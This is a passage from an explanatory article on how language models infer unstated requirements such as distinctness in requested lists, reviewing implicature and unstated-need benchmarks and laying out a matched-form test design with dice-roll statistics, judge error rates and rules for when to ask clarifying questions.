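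One way to teach the inference is to leave the word "distinct" out of the prompt but still score the model on whether its items differ. The training requests would have to include some where repeats are appropriate, such as those for dice rolls, labels and logs, as well as requests for names and jokes, with a suitable score for each. If 95% of the requests call for different items, a model that always varies its answers is right 95% of the time, so training teaches it little about the exceptions. If only half do, always varying is right half the time, and the model has to use the purpose of the request to do better. But an even mixture could also teach the model that repeats are wanted much more often than they are in real use, which might make it less likely to vary its answers to an ordinary request for names.

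The ImpRIF method trains models on requests with constraints that are implied but not stated. These constraints could include distinctness and novelty. For example, if the owner mentions Flour Power early in a conversation and later asks for twenty names, the score would give no credit for repeating Flour Power, even though the later message doesn't exclude it. Nobody seems to have published a training run of this kind for distinctness or novelty.

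Developers could instead have the model set a switch like MoDA's for itself. Jain and colleagues do something similar without training by classifying each request first, but a small open model often chose the wrong type. A model may also learn to ignore the switch. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained one to aim for the weighting of the scores specified in the prompt. In the maze, it scored 0.205 whether the prompt gave the standard weighting or a random one, because it had learned to answer one way regardless of the instruction.

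Springer and colleagues' method comes closer to matching variety to the request without a switch, because the model writes its description after reading the prompt. A request for a story allows many topics, while a question about Einstein's birthday allows few. But the method still applies to separate answers, and it wouldn't teach a model that twenty names in one list should all differ.

The remaining option is to have people judge whole lists. A rater who sees the owner's request and two lists of twenty names can choose the list with more useful options without needing a formula for sameness. Search engines can learn something similar from clicks, but a rater can also consider the names that nobody clicks on. Ordinary preference training already includes some of these judgements, because people sometimes ask for ten jokes and a rater then sees all ten. This may help explain why models repeat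 themselves less within a list than across calls. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of such ratings on distinctness.

Whole-list ratings would also have weaknesses. Twenty names form 190 pairs, so a tired rater may miss a reworded repeat that a program would catch. A rater who hasn't seen the owner's notebook can't tell which names are new to the owner. And a rater can't judge from one list whether a model rolls dice fairly, because any particular sequence of ten rolls is possible. To check responses to such requests, a program would have to compare the rates of repetition across many lists with those expected by chance.

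## Testing whether a system made the inference

A model that returns ten different bakery names may have inferred that the owner wanted them to differ. Or it may avoid repeats for everyone, including people who ask for ten rolls of a die. A developer may also have told it, in hidden instructions, never to repeat itself. The list looks the same in each case, so a tester has to change the request and see whether the answers change with it.

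Nobody seems to have run such a test for distinctness, but researchers have tested language models on other kinds of unstated meaning for several years. Their work shows several ways a model can score well without making the inference, or score badly despite making it.

### Tests of implicature

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, when Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party and he replies "I have to work", he means no. A model got an item right if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one or, when the developer didn't reveal probabilities, if it wrote the right answer. People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Models without instruction training scored between 51% and 61% when the prompt contained no examples. A 2023 revision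 added GPT-4, which scored about 82%, and 86.5% when the prompt included worked examples of the reasoning.

Those scores are out of date. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, repeated the test with newer models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89%. They also found that some of the differences between models had nothing to do with implicature. Cohere's Command R+ averaged 50.8% with the original prompts and 79.8% after they changed "Finish the following text" to "Finish the following text with yes or no" in three of the six. With the original wording of those three, the model hardly ever wrote "yes" or "no", so the program marked nearly all of its replies wrong. They also doubt some of the official answers. For example, the dataset treats "We're still shopping around" as a yes to the question "Have you found another school for the children?"

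A test of distinctness could mistake a formatting habit for a missed inference. If a model is asked for names and writes them in a paragraph, a scoring program that expects numbered lines will find no names and record a failure, even if they are all different.

Other tests use scalar implicature, in which a weak word suggests that a stronger one doesn't apply. "Some cookies were eaten" suggests that some were left. The strength of the suggestion varies, and "warm" suggests "not hot" much less reliably. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compares two ways of testing models on 60 such pairs of words. One is to compare the probabilities a model gives to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good", and the other is to ask the model directly which of the two it can conclude.

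The two methods agreed only weakly, with correlations typically between 0.10 and 0.25. When asked to choose between the two sentences, several small Qwen2 models picked the implicature almost every time, for both strong and weak pairs. People don't respond this way, so the near-perfect scores are a bad sign. In the prompts that Cho describes, the implicature is always option 1, so a model biased towards "1" would score just as well. The largest model had only seven billion parameters, so the study is more useful for designing tests than for judging current models.

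Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, included questions about number words. People usually take "I'm taking five courses" to mean exactly five, although it is also true of someone taking six. But "exactly" was the right answer to every number question, so anyone who always chose it would get them all right. Kang also explained to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in the prompt, what an implicature is before asking for an interpretation. Passing this test shows that a model can apply the idea after an explanation, but not that it would draw the inference unprompted.

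A listener also has to drop an implicature when the speaker cancels it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that cancels or weakens it. For example, "Some places nail them for tax" suggests that not all places do, until the speaker adds, "I think they all do that now." To pass, a model had to accept the implicature and then give it a lower probability after the follow-up. On remarks from real telephone conversations, people did both for 72% of items, while the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did so for 40%. On short dialogues written for tests, the figures were 90% and 76%.

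GPT-5.4's interpretation of a telephone remark stayed the same 96% of the time when the follow-up was irrelevant. When the follow-up should have strengthened or weakened that interpretation, it shifted in the right direction only 32% of the time. The method may partly explain this, because the researchers estimated each probability from ten replies. If GPT-5.4 accepted the implicature in all ten, the estimate could not rise, and a sample of ten would often miss a small fall.

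In a control experiment, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked the models about the implied claim alone. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every item about "some" and "all" right, so their success when the conversation was included doesn't show that they used what the speaker said.

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß et al., 2025) includes a test of redundant information, which is close to repetition. It adapts a children's test in which one of two answers breaks a rule of conversation. For the rule against redundancy, the bad answer to "Who is your best friend?" is "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes." Children aged about six or seven picked out such answers 78% of the time. Models trained on up to 100 million words preferred the better answer 59% of the time on average, and OLMo-1B, a small model trained on far more text, did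 so 83% of the time. The children's figure comes from only eight children, with five such items each. Recognizing a useless remark in someone else's answer is also probably easier than inferring from a request that one's own list shouldn't contain any.

### Tests of unstated needs

More recent tests use practical tasks. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) had models operate a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The model should also do two things the user doesn't mention: switch on mono audio, so that each earbud carries the full sound, and centre the volume balance, which is far to one side. Across 205 scenarios, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement 48.3% of the time. On average, it met 72.7% of a scenario's requirements, so many of its failures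 were partial.

The 48.3% doesn't estimate how often assistants satisfy people's unstated wishes in ordinary use. A program revised the scenarios to make leading models fail, and the final set includes only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models also couldn't ask the user anything. Most importantly, the user never stated the hidden requirement in any version. Without a version that asks for mono audio outright, we can't tell whether a model that leaves it off didn't realize that it matters, or realized but didn't find the setting.

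*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "Where is Lin Wei?", asked by someone who may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. Lin Wei is a character in a simulated town, and the model can learn whether she is busy only by calling a tool. The experiment used 100 questions and three versions of a system built on GPT-4o mini. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the unstated need.

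| Version | Can look up hidden facts | Estimates the unstated need first | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal | No | No | 0.22 |
| Ordinary tool use | Yes | No | 0.73 |
| AURA | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |

The rise from 0.22 to 0.80 looks like the value of inferring what the user wants. But the literal version had no way to find out whether Lin Wei was free, even if it guessed that the user cared. Access to the tools came with a gain of 0.51, and the separate step of estimating the need added only 0.07. (The version with ordinary tool use may have made some of the inferences without that step.)

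GPT-4o mini also served as the judge, and the score did not penalize unsupported extra claims. When people compared AURA's answers with those from ordinary tool use, they rated AURA's significantly lower for factual accuracy and found no clear advantage in other respects. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long. A judge of bakery names could have a similar weakness if it rewarded a long explanation of why each name is special.

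### Removing the reason for a requirement

A better design starts from a question that spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Most chatbots said to walk, although the car is needed for the wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that recommends driving may have realized that the car has to be there, or it may recommend driving whenever someone asks. To tell which, a tester can also ask whether the person should walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

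The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, with the two versions in each differing by a few words at most. They kept a pair only if at least four of five people agreed on the right answer to each version. The table shows how often some of the ten models and the people who checked the pairs acted on the hidden requirement.

| | When it applied | When it didn't apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
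| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score in the first column but ranks fourth by the difference between the columns. That difference is zero for a model that ignores the requirement and 100 points for a perfect one. The human scores are slightly inflated because the same answers determined which pairs stayed in the test.

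Apparent improvements can disappear under this comparison. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for achieving the goal barely changed its first score, but the model wrongly acted on the requirement about five percentage points more often.

No published benchmark appears to test whether a system infers that the items requested should be distinct. NoveltyBench and Parikh's one-word test collect one item per call, so nothing in those requests implies that the answers should differ. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) uses 198 conversations to test whether models notice needs that users imply. In that study, six standard benchmarks only weakly predicted one of the skills tested, offering something useful after finishing a task. General test scores may be an equally poor guide to whether a model understands that a request for ten names means ten different names.

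### Building a matched-form test

Such a benchmark wouldn't be hard to build. The tester writes each request in several forms that differ as little as possible. Here are two examples.

| Form | Names | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare | Give me ten names for my bakery. | Draw ten tickets from a raffle numbered 1 to 20. |
| Explicit | Give me ten different names for my bakery. | Draw ten different tickets from a raffle numbered 1 to 20. |
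| Control | Give me ten suitable names for my bakery. | Draw ten winning tickets from a raffle numbered 1 to 20. |
| Repeats are right | Write ten labels for my boxes of rye bread. | Spin a wheel numbered 1 to 20 ten times. |

The numbers are a closer match than the names because only the situation changes. A drawn raffle ticket normally stays out of the drum, while a wheel can stop at 7 twice. As in the car-wash study, people should check that each situation calls for the answer the tester has in mind.

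For the first three forms, a list passes if it has ten suitable items and no two count as the same. The explicit score measures ability, because the model doesn't have to infer anything about repeats. The explicit score minus the bare score measures missing inference.

Suppose a model passes 90% of 200 explicit requests and 80% of 200 bare ones. The gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much chance would typically move the result, is

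√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 3 and 17 points. The model does miss the inference sometimes, but the test is too small to measure how often with any precision. A gap of five points, between 90% and 85%, would take about 680 requests per form to detect reliably.

The tester can measure the gap more precisely by using the same 200 subjects in both forms. Suppose the model passes only the explicit form for 24 subjects and only the bare form for four. The gap is still 20 out of 200, but the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, because subjects that are easy or hard in both forms no longer add noise.

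The control form tests whether any extra word makes the model answer more carefully. If "suitable" raises the score as much as "different" does, the gain doesn't come from stating the requirement. Li, Zhang and colleagues used irrelevant clauses as a control and found almost no effect. Stating the hidden requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points more than an irrelevant clause did, but most models gained seven points or less.

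A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model made the inference. The next table gives invented results for three models, as the share of lists without repeats.

| Model | Ten different tickets | Ten tickets | Ten spins | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 80% | 7% | Sometimes misses the unstated requirement |
| B | 98% | 98% | 95% | Avoids repeats whatever the request |
| C | 60% | 60% | 7% | Makes the inference but can't always carry it out |

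Models B and C both have a gap of zero. The wheel test shows that Model B, which otherwise looks best, treats every request alike, since ten fair spins of a 20-number wheel would all be different only about 6.5% of the time. Model C needs help producing the items, perhaps from a program that checks for repeats, and training it to read requests better would be wasted effort.

The tester also has to control what else the model has been told. A chatbot's developer often adds hidden instructions before the user's message, and one of these may forbid repeats. Running the test with and without those instructions shows how much they affect the result.

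The same design works for novelty. The owner could mention Rise & Shine, Daily Bread and Flour Power early in a conversation and later ask for "ten names to consider". The explicit form would be "ten names I haven't mentioned", and the score would be the share of answers that leave out all three. For the opposite case, she could ask for ten names to put on a staff ballot, which should probably include her own favourites. The earlier names need to appear in the conversation, because the model could avoid names in a notebook it can't see only by chance.

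### The dice check

A request for ten rolls of an ordinary die is a convenient test of over-application, because the tester can calculate what fair rolls look like. Each face has a (5/6)¹⁰ chance of never appearing, so the average number of different faces is

6 × (1 − (5/6)¹⁰) ≈ 5.03

Each roll after the first has a 5/6 chance of differing from the one before, so the chance of no immediate repeat in ten rolls is

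(5/6)⁹ ≈ 0.19

One list without an immediate repeat is therefore weak evidence. Five such lists in a row would happen by chance about 0.03% of the time. In 200 lists from a fair die, about 39 would have no immediate repeat, usually between 28 and 50. A model that produces 150 such lists is avoiding repeats that the request called for, and one that never immediately repeats a number has misread the request.

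Counting how often each face appears reveals a subtler version of the mistake. A model may produce a few immediate repeats but still use every face once or twice. All six faces then appear in every list, whereas they appear in only 27% of lists from a fair die.

Models also produce some numbers too often and sample poorly even from distributions they can describe, so a wrong rate of repetition doesn't always mean that they misread the request. Shuffling the model's rolls helps to separate the two problems. Suppose a list of ten die rolls contains five 4s and one of each other face, with no two 4s in a row. The five 4s show a bias towards that number. But only 2.4% of random orderings would keep all of them apart, so the model also seems to space them out. If many lists show the same spacing, bias towards 4 can't explain it.

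If the model can run code, it may call a random number generator. The rolls will then be fair, and the call is good evidence that the model understood that the user wanted independent draws. The tester should record these cases separately, because they aren't evidence of how the model itself samples.

The dice check doesn't cover requests for identical items, such as labels. A model could pass it and still put a different slogan on each label. If the request is for ten identical labels, ten matching labels should pass, and so should one label with a note to print it ten times.

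### More items than exist

Some requests can't be met in full. Only four US states begin with A: Alabama, Alaska, Arizona and Arkansas. If someone asks for ten, the model has to give up the number, or else give up distinctness or accuracy. The best answer lists the four and explains that there are no more. The possible failures are worth counting separately:

- The model repeats a state to reach ten, which sacrifices distinctness.
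- It adds Albuquerque or invents a state, which sacrifices accuracy.
- It lists four and stops without comment, which leaves the user to wonder whether the list is complete.

The small Gemma model made the first mistake 40 times when it filled the second half of its list of constellations with "Volans". A matched version would have limited the request to as many constellations as the model could recall, which would have shown whether it repeated "Volans" because it ran out of names.

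These requests need counterparts that can only just be met, because otherwise a model could score well by always saying that there aren't enough items. Eight states begin with M, so a request for eight should get all eight, and a request for ten should get eight and an explanation. There are ten prime numbers below 30, so asking for nine, ten, eleven and twelve of them shows whether the model changes its behaviour at eleven or only when the request is obviously excessive.

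Such lists also test whether the model infers which requirement matters more to the asker. If the owner asks for ten local flour suppliers and only six exist, she may welcome a seventh from the next county as long as the model labels it clearly, but invented suppliers would waste her time.

### When the model should ask

For some requests, a system can't safely assume either reading. For example, someone who asks for twenty customer names to test a database may or may not want repeats. Asking the user makes sense when the expected trouble from a wrong guess is greater than the trouble of answering a question.

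Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute and a wrong list wastes three. By the earlier calculation, there is a 44% chance that the customer names need to be different, so the model's best guess, that they don't, would waste 1.32 minutes on average. That is longer than answering a question takes, so the model should ask. For the bakery, the best guess is wrong about 6% of the time and would waste 0.18 minutes on average, so asking whether she wants different names would only annoy her.

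A benchmark should therefore include both kinds of request and subtract points for needless questions. When the model asks a question, the tester can give a prepared reply, such as "include two duplicates", and score the final list. Otherwise a model could earn credit for a good question and then ignore the answer. A model could also deserve credit for giving a list straight away and stating its assumption, since the user can correct the assumption as quickly as they could answer a question.

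Models may need to improve at choosing what to ask. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), a test of how well models draw out unstated requirements in an interview, found that they did moderately well on a product's content and how it should work, but almost all uncovered less than 1% of the requirements about style. The bakery owner has unstated wishes about both content, such as which names she has already considered, and style, such as whether she likes puns.

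### Keeping paraphrases from passing

A program can check answers exactly for raffle tickets, dice and US states. Bakery names need a judge, usually another language model, and a lenient judge would let a model pass by rewording the same few names.

The judge needs a definition of a duplicate that goes beyond wording. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a prompt for writing exam questions that treats two questions as duplicates if they test the same concept, use the same main method or follow the same pattern of reasoning, even with different numbers and scenarios. For the bakery, two names would be duplicates if the owner would consider them one choice. The paper also removes questions with an embedding similarity above 0.90, but a cut-off that high would miss many reworded names.

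The tester can measure the judge's mistakes by adding pairs with known answers. For example, the judge should match Golden Crust with Crusts of Gold, but not The Golden Crust with The Upper Crust. Even small error rates matter, because ten names form 45 pairs. If the judge wrongly matches 1% of different pairs, independently, it will fail about 36% of ten-name lists that contain no repeats.

Errors of this kind can hide the effect being tested. Suppose the true scores are 90% and 80%, each bad list contains one repeat, and the judge also misses 20% of repeats. The measured scores would be about 59% and 53%, which cuts the gap by about half. Having people check every pair that the judge matches would remove most of the false matches, and there should be few enough pairs to make this practical.

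The judge should also not know which form of the request produced a list. In the car-wash study, a judge that knew the hidden requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement didn't apply. When the same model saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, its decisions matched the true result in all 480 cases. The simplest way to test distinctness is to have the judge group the items that count as the same. A program then applies the rule for the request's form, so that three matching labels for rye bread count as correct and three matching bakery names don't.

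A judge from a different developer than the model under test is safer, because related models may share blind spots. Removing each name's explanation before judging also helps, since different explanations can make the same idea look like two ideas.

### Varying the wording, number and language

A test that always uses "Give me ten" may measure only how a model responds to that phrase. People also write "I need ten options", "what could I call it?" or "brainstorm some names with me". Korde and Resnik's results show how much a few words can change a score. If the gap appears with one phrasing and vanishes with another with the same purpose, the model is probably relying on the wording. Each phrasing should appear in every form, because otherwise a difference between phrasings could be mistaken for a difference between forms.

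List length also affects the results. Even the worst models seldom repeat an item in a list of three, so short lists reveal little difference between models. In very long lists, most models fail whether or not the request includes "different". Suppose each new name has a 1% chance of repeating an earlier one. About 91% of ten-name lists will have no repeats, but only 61% of fifty-name lists will, even though the error rate per name is the same. The tester should therefore compare the forms of the request at the same length and report the number of repeats per list as well as the pass rate. The most informative lengths are those at which the model usually, but not always, passes the explicit form.

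Translation can change what the request states. In French, "dix noms différents" asks for ten names that differ, but "différents" before a noun usually means "various", which is weaker. In Japanese, a number normally comes with a counter word. Ten *mai*, the counter for flat objects such as labels, suggests physical copies, while ten *an*, the counter for proposals, suggests separate ideas. A bare Japanese request may therefore include information that the English one leaves out. Native speakers should write the forms from scratch, and the tester should compare languages by the gap in scores between forms, because a low score in one language may only mean that the model has a smaller vocabulary in that language.

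Finally, each round of testing should use new subjects. The car-wash question became famous within days, and a newer model may have learned its answer from the discussion. A model could just as easily learn that a request for ten raffle tickets is a test. Asking for a florist's list of bouquets or a teacher's list of essay topics would show whether it can make the same inference about a request it hasn't seen before.
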